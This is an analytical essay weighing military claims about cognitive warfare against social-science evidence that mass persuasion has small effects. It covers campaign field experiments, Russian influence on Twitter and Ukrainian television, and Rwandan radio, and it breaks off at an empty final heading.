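# The limits of mass persuasion and what they imply for cognitive warfare

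## What cognitive warfare promises and how persuasion is measured

Cognitive warfare is a military term for efforts in a conflict to change how an adversary's people, soldiers or leaders think and decide. Over the past decade, officers and analysts in China, the United States and other NATO countries have described the human mind as a battlefield where a state can win before its army moves. Many social scientists who study elections, advertising and propaganda doubt this. They read the evidence as showing that messages sent to large populations usually change attitudes and behaviour little or not at all, a view called minimal effects. If they are right, influencing public opinion is a weak way to defeat another state, and states that fear such an attack may be protecting the wrong thing.

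### What the term means

Cognitive warfare has no agreed definition. François du Cluzel, a French officer and early advocate on whose work NATO has built, called it "the art of using technologies to alter the cognition of human targets", mostly without their knowledge or consent. Frank Hoffman, a retired US defence official, quotes him in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025). NATO's more recent writing is broader. Tanna Krewson, who was the architect of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, gives her own views in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025). She describes it as "the deliberate targeting of human and machine cognition" to influence what people think, feel and ultimately do, and adds that an attacker can pursue this by any means, in peace or war.

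It is unclear how far cognitive warfare differs from older practice. A standard definition of propaganda, which *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (2025) repeats, already includes a deliberate attempt to "manipulate cognitions and direct behaviour". Psychological operations (PSYOP), the military version, are planned communications meant to influence the attitudes, emotions and behaviour of a chosen audience in support of a military or political goal. Du Cluzel said that psychological warfare tries to change what people think, while cognitive warfare tries to change how they reason. Hoffman doubts that this distinction is valid or useful.

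In Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), Bonnie Rushing and Shouhuai Xu draw a sharper distinction, based on how success is measured. A psychological operation succeeds when attitudes or behaviour shift, and cognitive warfare succeeds when the opponent decides later or worse than he otherwise would. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who wrote the Army's Information Advantage concept for 2030, objects in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that psychological operations have always aimed at enemy decisions. He adds that a new label hides the reasons earlier programmes failed. He seems to be largely right about methods, but the measure of success does change, and anyone who claims to have degraded an enemy's decisions has to show that the decisions got worse.

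In its July 2025 report on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the US Senate Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and relate it to existing doctrine by 31 March 2026. The committee complained of "frequent conflation of terms", according to a Washington Times story reposted by the blog Station HYPO. The deadline passed without a public definition, and in September the researcher Robert Green was still asking for one in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) nonetheless reported in April that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was starting a cognitive warfare initiative. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO EN BLOC 1* also records a House member's proposal to replace the term "Military information support operations", the official name for PSYOP, with "Psychological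 and Cognitive Warfare" in a list in US law.

### The proponents' case

Krewson argues that influence is far cheaper than tanks or aircraft and can reach every phone in a country. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) add in *Cognitive Warfare* that the attacker also burdens the defender. A false story takes minutes to write and can reappear under a new account after each removal. The targeted government has to establish the facts, get legal clearance and agree a line with its allies before it speaks.

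Proponents also argue that the messages work because people are less rational than they believe, so an attacker who knows which symbols, fears and grievances move a group can provoke it into reacting before it reflects. Krewson says that 85–90% of thinking runs on emotion, instinct and unconscious processes, though she concedes that the figure is debated. Even an exact figure would not show how much a given message influences a given person. She recalls a NATO event in 2023 at which most national representatives agreed that their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. She considers this a dangerous blind spot, but the answers are also consistent with the representatives overestimating how easily others are fooled.

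On this account, artificial intelligence removes the trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each. Green even treats personal data as the defining feature of cognitive warfare, because models can now draft messages for millions of individual profiles at once, work that analysts used to do by hand. Krewson's example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the security services. Leaked documents describe a system that mines social media profiles and generates propaganda to suit them, and the company claims to have built virtual profiles of more than 2,000 US political figures.

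Much of what proponents of cognitive warfare want does not require changing anyone's opinion. Rushing and Xu write that it "may degrade decisions without changing attitudes at all". They build on the OODA loop, a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that does so faster and more accurately gains the advantage. An attacker can interfere at each step. He can flood the observer with contradictory reports, push staff officers towards different readings of the same event, make a commander hesitate, or cause a needless halt. Chinese military authors whom Hoffman surveys similarly write of spreading insecurity and mistrust inside an enemy's ranks to increase friction and doubt.

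Rushing and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario set in Norland, an invented country whose government is about to ratify an agreement giving allied forces access to its bases. An ambiguous accident happens on a supply route. Within hours the adversary's accounts blame foreign troops, and when officials deny it, the story becomes one of a cover-up. For 72 hours the allied commander and the Norland ministries have to decide whether to stop convoys, impose curfews, name a culprit and keep to the ratification timetable. Months of earlier messaging have reduced trust in official statements, so corrections take hold slowly. The staff argue, decisions come late, and at least one convoy halts unnecessarily. The attacker can benefit from this disruption without having made anyone in Norland believe a particular claim.

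The theory is coherent, and research on votes and opinions may not be able to test all of it, but it is still only a theory. The paper states that Norland rests on no operational data and that its indicators are illustrative and were not measured.

### Syria, 2013

Krewson's first real case is Syria. On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, a year after President Obama had called the use of such weapons a red line. Russian media, diplomats and proxy accounts, helped by botnets and troll farms, suggested that the attack might be a false flag or the footage staged. They exploited mistrust from the false claims about weapons of mass destruction made before the Iraq war. The US government hesitated, gave up the idea of strikes and accepted a deal brokered by Russia. Krewson calls this one of the clearest examples of cognitive warfare against military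 command, because Russia won by paralysing a decision before the fight began.

Krewson shows that Russia spread doubt and that the United States then did not strike, but she only asserts that the first caused the second. Her only source for the episode is a BBC report of the US–Russian agreement on Syria's chemical weapons, which is evidence that a deal took place but not of why Washington accepted it. Her account also includes two other possible causes. The public was already mistrustful after Iraq, which might have held Obama back even if Moscow had said nothing. The deal also offered a way to deal with the weapons without bombing, which a president could prefer even if he was certain who had carried out the attack. Separating these explanations would take minutes, memoirs or interviews in which officials say that doubts of Russian origin changed their advice, and Krewson cites none.

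Her account of Mozambique has a similar gap. She writes that insurgents aligned with Islamic State used graphic propaganda and false claims online between 2019 and 2021 to empty towns before attacking them, and that many of the more than 400,000 people displaced by 2020 fled rumours rather than fighting. But the same insurgents were assassinating local leaders and striking energy infrastructure, which also gave people good reason to leave. The article she cites for the online campaign dates from 2015, four years before the campaign began.

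### What a persuasion effect is

Neither case shows what would have happened without the messages. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers approximate it with a comparison group of people who did not get the message but otherwise resemble those who did in every respect that matters. The persuasion effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between the two groups.

Suppose 1,000 people watch a video attacking military aid to an ally and 1,000 similar people watch something unrelated. Afterwards, 46% of the first group and 44% of the second oppose the aid. The video's effect is the difference, two percentage points. The same result can be described as a rise of about 4.5% in opposition, which sounds larger. Surveying only the first group, before and after the video, would not isolate the video's effect. If a scandal about the aid broke that week, opposition would rise even among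 people who never saw the video, and researchers would mistake the scandal's effect for the video's.

Many studies ask for answers on a scale instead of a yes or no, and the scales differ. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers vary. For example, if people rate their support for the aid from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, and the groups' averages differ by 5 points, the effect is 5/25, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion roughly in half, the SD is about 50 percentage points, so the video's two-point effect is about 0.04 SD.

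The strength of the conclusions a result can support depends on how the two groups were formed. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, assign each a message at random and question them, usually right away. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, party and temperament, and even in traits nobody thought to record. But the setting tends to exaggerate the effect of a single message, because participants are paid to read to the end, see no rival messages and answer before they have had time to forget. Survey experiments also cannot show what years of repetition could do, including the slow erosion of trust that proponents worry about most.

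A field experiment also assigns people at random, but it takes place in ordinary life. Researchers might send leaflets or canvassers to some households and not to others, then survey both groups weeks later or check who voted. People can bin the leaflet or leave the door shut, as they can in a real campaign, and this lowers the average effect. The households assigned to canvassing might differ from the rest by half a point, which is what the campaign got for its money. If one in four of them opened the door, the conversations had an effect of about two points on those households, provided that the visit did nothing to the others.

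Researchers cannot randomly assign who sees a hostile state's propaganda, so research on real influence operations (organised and often covert attempts to sway an audience) relies heavily on observational studies, which compare people who saw the material with people who did not. Selection bias makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Regular readers of a pro-Kremlin website, for example, will hold more pro-Kremlin views than other people even if the site has never changed anyone's mind, because those views drew them to it. Researchers can adjust for party, age and earlier opinions, and can question the same people before and after exposure, but they cannot adjust for differences they have not measured.

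### Counting posts, and finding nothing

Claims about influence operations often rest on counts of activity rather than measurements of persuasion. Rushing and Xu report that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected over 45,000 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and recorded more than 2.3 million pieces of disinformation. These figures show that Beijing is making a large effort, but they include no comparison group, so they can't show whether the campaign changed Taiwanese opinion, by how much, or in which direction. Views and likes are hardly better evidence, because some come from the operation's own accounts or from people who already agreed, and a post counted as "seen" may only have appeared in a feed while the user scrolled past. Taiwanese research that Hoffman cites concluded that China's persistent efforts in Taiwan had not been very effective.

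Proponents recognize this problem. Rushing and colleagues reject reach and engagement as measures of success and propose others, such as the time from an incident to a decision or the number of decisions later reversed. These are better measures because they track decisions, but they do not show what caused them. A slow decision may result from hostile messaging, a cautious lawyer or a hard problem. Livieratos thinks nobody will ever be able to separate these causes in actual war, even with observers in the enemy's command post, because nobody can observe the decision the enemy would otherwise have made. Confident claims of success therefore have little evidence to support them, though Livieratos adds that this does not make cognitive warfare ineffective.

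The opposite mistake is to read "no effect detected" as "no effect". In the video example, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap between groups of 1,000. The usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points. Because this range includes zero, the researchers would report that they had detected no effect. But it also includes six points, which would decide many elections. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of one point, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. With 100,000 in each and a measured gap of 0.1 points, the interval would shrink to about −0.3 to +0.5. That would not prove the effect to be zero, but it would rule out a five-point shift in opinion.

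## Why many social scientists think mass persuasion is weak

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Jean Nicod Institute, has made the best-known theoretical case for minimal effects. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust, that they reject true claims more often than they accept false ones, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion therefore fail. The evidence that campaigns fail comes mainly from field experiments on American voters and does not depend on his account of the mind.

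### Why evolution should not leave people gullible

Mercier starts from an argument that Richard Dawkins and a colleague made in the 1970s and 1980s. Communication lasts within a species only if both sides gain from it on average. Senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop signalling, and receivers who lost by listening would evolve to ignore the signals. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mercier gives the example of gazelles that leap on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle cannot do this, so the leap reliably shows that a chase would be wasted, and the dogs benefit from heeding it even though they want to eat the gazelle.

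On this view, human ancestors started out hard to influence rather than gullible. Chimpanzees, which Mercier takes as a rough guide to those ancestors, mostly ignore a person who points something out to them. Humans accept far more from one another, and they could come to do so only because they got better at telling good information from bad. Mercier calls these abilities open vigilance. In a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books review of *Not Born Yesterday*, he writes that they let people "accept most beneficial messages" while "rejecting most harmful messages".

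The theory predicts that tired or distracted people become harder to persuade, because someone who cannot check a claim ignores it by default. Mercier thinks research supports this and points to the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours but won hardly any real converts.

The evolutionary argument shows only that listening to others must benefit people on average, so it cannot settle how often deception succeeds. Human communication evolved mostly among people who knew each other, and people could still often misjudge what they hear from strangers or see on screens. Mercier accepts that the modern environment is very different, but he thinks its main effect is to make people reject too much of what they are told. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but does not accept that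 deception is therefore rare or usually unsuccessful.

### What a message has to get past

Open vigilance begins with what Mercier calls plausibility checking. People compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to discard it if it clashes. Someone told that there is an elephant in the garden will doubt it because of what he knows about elephants and gardens. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome this first reaction. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has a reason to tell it. People ignore even an honest and well-informed brother's advice to fold when they are playing poker against him, because he benefits if they fold.

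When people have little information, they give other people's views some weight, but less than their own. In experiments where participants estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then see a stranger's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it. If the two can talk, the better-informed one has more influence.

A mass message can use few of these routes. A passenger who sees an advertisement on the underground cannot judge the advertiser's competence, suspects its motives and has no time for a long argument. He can only check whether the message seems plausible given what he already believes, so mostly people who already agree will accept it. *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (Darwinian Business, 2022) quotes Mercier's conclusion that propagandists can move an audience only "at the margin", on issues where people are ambivalent or hold weak opinions. A hostile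 government has an obvious motive to mislead, so its messages should be especially unpersuasive when people know the source. A fake account hides the source, but people still have little reason to trust a stranger.

Research on news judgements supports the claim that people err towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true stories and of stories that fact-checkers had found false. On average, participants rated the true stories 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than the false ones, a large difference. They were also better at recognizing false stories as false than true stories as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Political loyalty did not measurably change how well participants told true stories from false ones, but they were considerably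 more sceptical of news that went against their politics.

These participants knew they were judging accuracy, which people scrolling through a feed may not stop to do. Propagandists can also use selected true stories instead of outright falsehoods, and ratings of fact-checked fabrications do not measure resistance to that. The bias towards doubt could even help an attacker who wants people to distrust their own government's statements, as in the Norland scenario.

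### Beliefs that people rarely act on

Mercier also has to explain why so many people profess absurd beliefs. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which come from perception or simple testimony and guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but which have little connection to what they do. For example, people in Pakistan who believe that their intelligence services commit crimes tend to keep quiet out of fear, while people who say that the CIA organized the attacks of 11 September 2001 hold conferences about it, as if they had nothing to fear from the CIA.

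Mercier's best-known case is Pizzagate, the rumour that Hillary Clinton's circle was abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. In December 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch went there with an assault rifle to free the children. Anyone who truly believed the story would have had reason to attempt a rescue, but Mercier observes in Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* that Welch was the only one who did. Most of the others left one-star reviews. They may have given up little by professing the belief, and gained standing among fellow believers. People can even prove their loyalty to a group by making an outrageous claim, because it makes them unwelcome everywhere else.

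False beliefs sometimes lead people to harm themselves, but Mercier argues that persuasion is rarely the main cause. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of the Greek and Roman physicians who recommended it. The idea of drawing something bad out of a sick body seems to occur to people unprompted, and learned authorities then justify it. He explains reluctance to vaccinate in a similar way, but admits that he has no good explanation for the popularity of homoeopathy in France.

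The distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs is useful but hard to test, because often the only sign that a belief is reflective is that the believer has not acted on it. It also gives only limited reassurance to a government facing sabotage or riots, because a rumour that leads one person in a million to pick up a rifle can cause a crisis even if its average effect on behaviour is almost zero.

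### Propaganda under dictators

Mercier reads the history of propaganda the same way. He cites a study that compared German cities where Hitler gave campaign speeches in the late 1920s and early 1930s with similar cities where he did not, and found no difference in the Nazi vote. He says that once in power, the Nazis made people who were already anti-Semitic more likely to express their hatred or act on it, but had no effect on others. He attributes most outward devotion in dictatorships to fear. He quotes a North Korean coal miner who says that he and his neighbour both know the regime is to blame for their situation: "But we're not stupid enough to talk about it."

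Fear explains silence better than it explains sincere support. Max Beilby, who wrote the Darwinian Business review, notes that a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers used survey methods that let Russians reveal their views indirectly and still found widespread support for the war. He concedes that this doesn't settle whether state television persuaded them, since they may have held such views before it repeated them. A government that controls domestic television also has advantages that a foreign one lacks.

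Mercier argues more broadly that an audience's circumstances and state of mind matter more than the propagandist's skill, and that a leader can at most provide a spark once people are ready for extreme action. The first chapter of *Not Born Yesterday*, available on Perlego, describes the Xhosa of South Africa, who were suffering under new British rule in the mid-nineteenth century (the text misdates this by a hundred years). Many killed their cattle and burned their crops after a young prophetess said the dead would rise and drive the British out. Such readiness is much harder to identify beforehand than afterwards. An adversary may also need to provide only the spark. If propaganda can make existing hatred more violent, as Mercier accepts that Nazi propaganda did, it can do serious damage without converting anyone.

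### Forty-nine experiments on American voters

The strongest direct evidence for minimal effects comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combined 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by real campaigns. In general elections, contact in the last two months before election day had an average effect of roughly zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that it persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

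A conversation at the door is the kind of contact most likely to persuade voters, but existing studies of personal contact were imprecise. Kalla and Broockman therefore conducted nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization. In the seven randomized studies, Working America first recruited voters by mail for an online survey, which covered dozens of subjects so that voters would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited with either a political message or an unrelated one, and both scripts opened the same way. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, so unopened doors did not dilute the result. The other two studies had no random assignment and tracked changes in opinion among voters the canvassers had reached and voters they had not.

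Across the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about two points. When Kalla and Broockman added their studies to the earlier ones on personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The evidence rules out a typical effect of five points but not an effect of one point.

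Bad canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, where all the candidates belonged to the same party. It also had clear effects early in general election campaigns, but they faded. Kalla and Broockman found four campaigns in which researchers had measured opinion more than once. The table gives the effects in those campaigns in percentage points.

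| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Rick Perry's campaign for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects of Perry's advertisements disappeared within a week. Kalla and Broockman attribute the early effects to messages that raise points voters are not yet hearing elsewhere. By election day, the press and the rival campaigns have given voters all the arguments they care to remember, and most voters decide by party loyalty. This also helps explain why survey experiments so often find persuasion.

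Effects appeared in two rare circumstances. One was when campaigns contacted voters early and researchers measured the effect immediately. The other was when a group that had spent heavily on finding persuadable voters campaigned against a candidate with unusually unpopular positions. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters, identified those who shared its view, and wrote to them about the Republican incumbent's record, which many had misunderstood. The letters raised support for his opponent by about four points. But most voters do not answer such surveys, so few campaigns could use this method at scale. Kalla and Broockman also warn that the handful of late effects they found may be flukes.

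Their evidence on television and online advertising was thin, with only two estimates for each for the last two months of a general election. All four were consistent with no effect, but one of the television estimates was also consistent with a gain of almost five points. They also acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign, and most of the 49 studies tested only a single contact.

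### Testing a whole campaign

Two later experiments addressed both gaps. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Minali Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) studied an eight-month online campaign against Donald Trump before the 2020 election. The campaign showed about 1.7 million voters in battleground states an average of 754 advertisements each and withheld them from a randomly chosen comparison group. The advertisements had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among voters whom the campaign's models expected to favour Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those expected to favour Trump. The fall could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

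The researchers took turnout from public records, which avoids the problems of surveys. But ballots are secret, so the records could not show whether anyone switched candidates.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) also measured attitudes in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*. They removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. In a study of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram, they found no detectable effect on what users knew, how they rated the candidates or whether they voted. These users still saw television and talked to friends who had seen the advertisements, so the experiment shows how little the advertisements added to everything else in an election year, but not what would happen if only one side were speaking.

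### Small effects in close elections

Critics reply that a small effect can still decide an election. Suppose a state has five million voters and a candidate is losing by 10,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so just over 5,000 switches would reverse the result. If one in 800 people reached switches, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess, the campaign would have to reach about four million people. If one in 175 does, it would have to reach fewer than 900,000, which a well-funded campaign could manage.

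The psychologist Sander van der Linden supports this objection by citing an effect of 0.39% and 282,000 votes. These figures match a Facebook experiment from the 2010 US congressional elections. Users who saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote, and the researchers estimated that the reminder brought out about 282,000 more people through their friends.

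The arithmetic is right, and "minimal" effects can still do harm. But the Facebook reminder got people to vote without trying to change whom they voted for, and it drew on the example of friends, whom people already trust. Kalla and Broockman never doubted that campaigns can raise turnout, and Working America raised it by about two points in North Carolina. A foreign state could try to raise turnout for one side, but it would need an election close enough for the effect to matter, and it could seldom be sure of that in advance. Small effects are much less useful to an attacker who has to turn a large majority, such as a public that supports a war by 65% to 35%.

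### Repetition

Another objection is the well-established illusory truth effect, in which claims feel truer when people have heard them before. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018), in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, found that people who had seen a false headline once before rated it as slightly more accurate, even if it went against their politics. This is a problem for Mercier's argument, because having heard a claim before is poor evidence that it is true.

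The effect has limits, though. Repetition did not help flatly absurd statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, which fits the idea that people check claims for plausibility. Repetition that slightly raises a headline's rating is also far less likely to change someone's vote, especially when the other side is repeating its message too. Aggarwal and colleagues tested heavy repetition in ordinary life, and even 754 advertisements per person barely changed who turned out to vote. But their experiment lasted only eight months, while a propaganda effort can last for decades, and no field experiment has run for that long.

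### Where persuasion does work

People do still respond to what they hear. Mercier says that dozens, perhaps hundreds, of experiments show people changing their views in the expected direction when they get a good argument or facts from a source they trust, though often by less than the evidence warrants. He knows of only two documented cases in which a correction backfired. Trusted newspapers and broadcasters can therefore inform a public, and a hostile state would gain more from winning that kind of trust than from sending more messages. Opinion can also change a lot over the years, as it has in the United States on gay rights.

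Campaigns also have more influence when voters can't rely on party loyalty to choose. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points on ballot measures, which are public votes on policy questions, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average in primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but its interval included zero. In a randomized study in North Carolina, canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor and about a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot named no parties. The leaflets had a clear effect only on the court race, about nine points, although some voters may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

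A dispute over a foreign base or an obscure treaty may resemble that court race more than a presidential election, because few people have firm views on such matters and the parties may not yet have taken sides. A hostile campaign would have its best chance of persuading people at that stage. On Kalla and Broockman's account, that chance would shrink once politicians and the press took up the issue.

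## Do the findings carry over to hostile states and war?

The field experiments on American voters tested domestic campaigns. A hostile state can hide who is speaking, lie more freely and keep going for decades, and in wartime it can back its messages with force. The best-studied hostile campaign is that of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran fake American social media accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. Its Twitter posts probably changed very few votes. Studies of television and radio have found larger effects, often among people already inclined to agree, but there is little rigorous evidence on how messages affect an enemy in war.

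### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016 and asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected the posts of every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and identified those from accounts that Twitter later attributed to the agency.

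About 63% of the users had at least one IRA post in their feeds, which implies the campaign could have reached about 32 million Americans. But 1% of users received 70% of the exposures, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates typical exposure, because the median user received no IRA posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

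The researchers compared each person's answers in April with their answers just before the election, and checked whether people who had received more IRA posts had changed more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in users' positions on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, or in how far apart users thought the candidates were. They estimated that the posts lowered the Trump vote among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase.

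### How large an effect the study rules out

Failing to detect an effect does not show that it is negligible, so Eady and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects at least as large as a chosen limit. For attitudes, they tested separately against effects of +0.2 SD or more and −0.2 SD or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level lets them conclude that the effect lies between the two limits. This is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval falling between them, which it did for 17 of the 18 outcomes.

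The limit of 0.2 SD was generous, because most campaigns have smaller effects. The tests therefore rule out a large shift in attitudes but not one of the size that domestic campaigns occasionally produce.

The estimate for votes is more informative. At the top of its interval, Trump gained 0.78 points among Twitter users. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so this would have added about 0.16 points (0.78 × 0.21) to his share of the total vote. If all those votes had come from Hillary Clinton, the gap between the candidates would have changed by twice as much, or about 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. To account for that margin, the IRA would have had to move about 1.8% of Twitter users from Clinton to Trump, more than twice the top of the interval.

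Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by about 0.7, both narrower margins than in Wisconsin, which Eady and colleagues call his narrowest win. A shift of 0.33 points would have been enough to decide Michigan. But Clinton would still have lost the presidency if she had won Michigan and Pennsylvania, so she needed to overturn a margin at least as wide as Wisconsin's.

This calculation assumes that Wisconsin's voters used Twitter at the national rate and that they received and responded to IRA posts as the sample did. It also assumes that users did not pass the effect on to people outside Twitter. Most importantly, it assumes that the estimate measures the posts' causal effect, but the study is observational, and whatever led people to follow accounts that shared IRA posts may also have influenced how their views changed.

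The researchers could measure only potential exposure, because they could not see which posts people read. The heaviest recipients were also committed Republicans, who could not move much further towards Trump. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the IRA failed to reach persuadable voters than that its posts would have failed to persuade them. A better-targeted campaign might have a larger effect.

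The results also cover only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. The study did not examine the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which reached voters through news outlets they already followed. It also did not measure the effects of the scandal itself. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked. That belief would have given them a reason to distrust their elections, and people who exaggerated the IRA's power would have contributed to the harm by spreading it.

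### Eighty-two studies of influence operations

The broadest evidence that influence operations work comes from a review by Laura Courchesne, Jacob Shapiro and Isra Thange for Princeton University's Empirical Studies of Conflict Project. It covers 82 studies, published between 1995 and 2020, that compared people in a target population who were exposed to an operation with people who were not. According to *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021), the review found that such operations can measurably change beliefs and behaviour. The strongest findings concern newspapers, radio and television over periods of four to thirty years, and social media over a few days. None of the studies measured effects over weeks or months, which is how long most election campaigns and international crises last.

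The review is weaker support for cognitive warfare than the number of studies suggests. It defines influence operations broadly enough to include vaccination campaigns and the effect of Fox News on American voters. Only one study examined a foreign government's use of social media to sway voters in a democracy. That study, which also concerned the IRA on Twitter, found no effect.

Most of the measured effects were also modest. *Mass media, propaganda, and social influence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated the effects in 44 of the same 82 studies as small or less than small, and those in only four as large. These ratings are rough judgements because the studies report their results in such different ways. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the true effects are probably smaller still.

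### Russian television in Ukraine

Some of the best evidence against minimal effects comes from broadcasting. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Ukrainian towns near the Russian border. Because of the terrain, some received Russian analogue television clearly while their neighbours received none. Residents had not chosen whether the signal reached them, so the comparison avoids much of the usual selection bias. Pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections where the signal was available.

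The broadcasts mainly influenced people who had supported pro-Russian candidates before. Opponents of Russia either did not respond or moved further away, so the average effect depended on who lived in the area. Suppose, for illustration, that the broadcasts raise the pro-Russian vote by 10 points among sympathisers and lower it by 5 points among opponents. In a district with 70% sympathisers and 30% opponents, the pro-Russian vote rises by 5.5 points. If those shares are reversed, it falls by half a point. A result from eastern Ukraine may therefore not apply in Kyiv, let alone Warsaw.

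Peisakhin and Rozenas reject the explanation that the broadcasts only got existing supporters to vote, because their survey showed that attitudes had changed too. But few committed opponents seem to have converted. Russian television most likely won back wavering sympathisers or strengthened their support at a time when their president had fled and Russia had just annexed Crimea. This fits Mercier's view that propaganda works at the margin, but also shows that marginal effects can be large enough to matter in an election.

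A foreign broadcast can also backfire. In Croatia, exposure to Serbian radio raised the vote for an extreme Croatian nationalist party that was hostile to Serbs by 2.6 percentage points.

A later survey suggests that Russia was building on opinions that many Ukrainians already held. Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues asked 903 Ukrainians about 15 narratives that Russia was promoting, such as the claim that the International Monetary Fund had enslaved Ukraine for its natural resources (*Donetsk don't tell*, 2025). More people agreed with each narrative than had heard it, so many evidently found these claims plausible without any help from Russia. In one case, 36% agreed with the narrative and only about 12% had heard it.

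People who watched three television channels owned by Viktor Medvedchuk, an ally of Vladimir Putin, were more likely than others to agree with 14 of the 15 narratives. Followers of partisan Telegram channels were no more likely to agree with any of them. Viewers may have chosen the channels because they already agreed, so the survey cannot show that television persuaded them. Any effect was limited. Regular viewers were only 13% more likely to want closer relations with Russia, and after years of such broadcasts Ukrainian opinion had not moved towards Moscow's goals. Maschmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is why Russia invaded.

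### Propaganda and violence

The most striking evidence that propaganda can make existing hatred more violent comes from one of the 82 studies in the review, David Yanagizawa-Drott's work on the 1994 Rwandan genocide. He compared villages that could receive RTLM, a radio station that urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of this effect was indirect, because militias also grew in villages near those with reception.

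Radio did not create the hostility between the groups, and the government and army were organizing the killing. RTLM may have persuaded some listeners that Tutsis were a threat, but it also told them that the authorities approved of killing and that others were taking part. The study cannot fully separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of these signals. Another study in the review found that German soldiers with long exposure to Nazi radio took greater risks in combat. In both cases, a regime or its allies were mobilizing their own side. A foreign enemy would find it much harder to speak to those audiences with the same authority.

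### What changes in war

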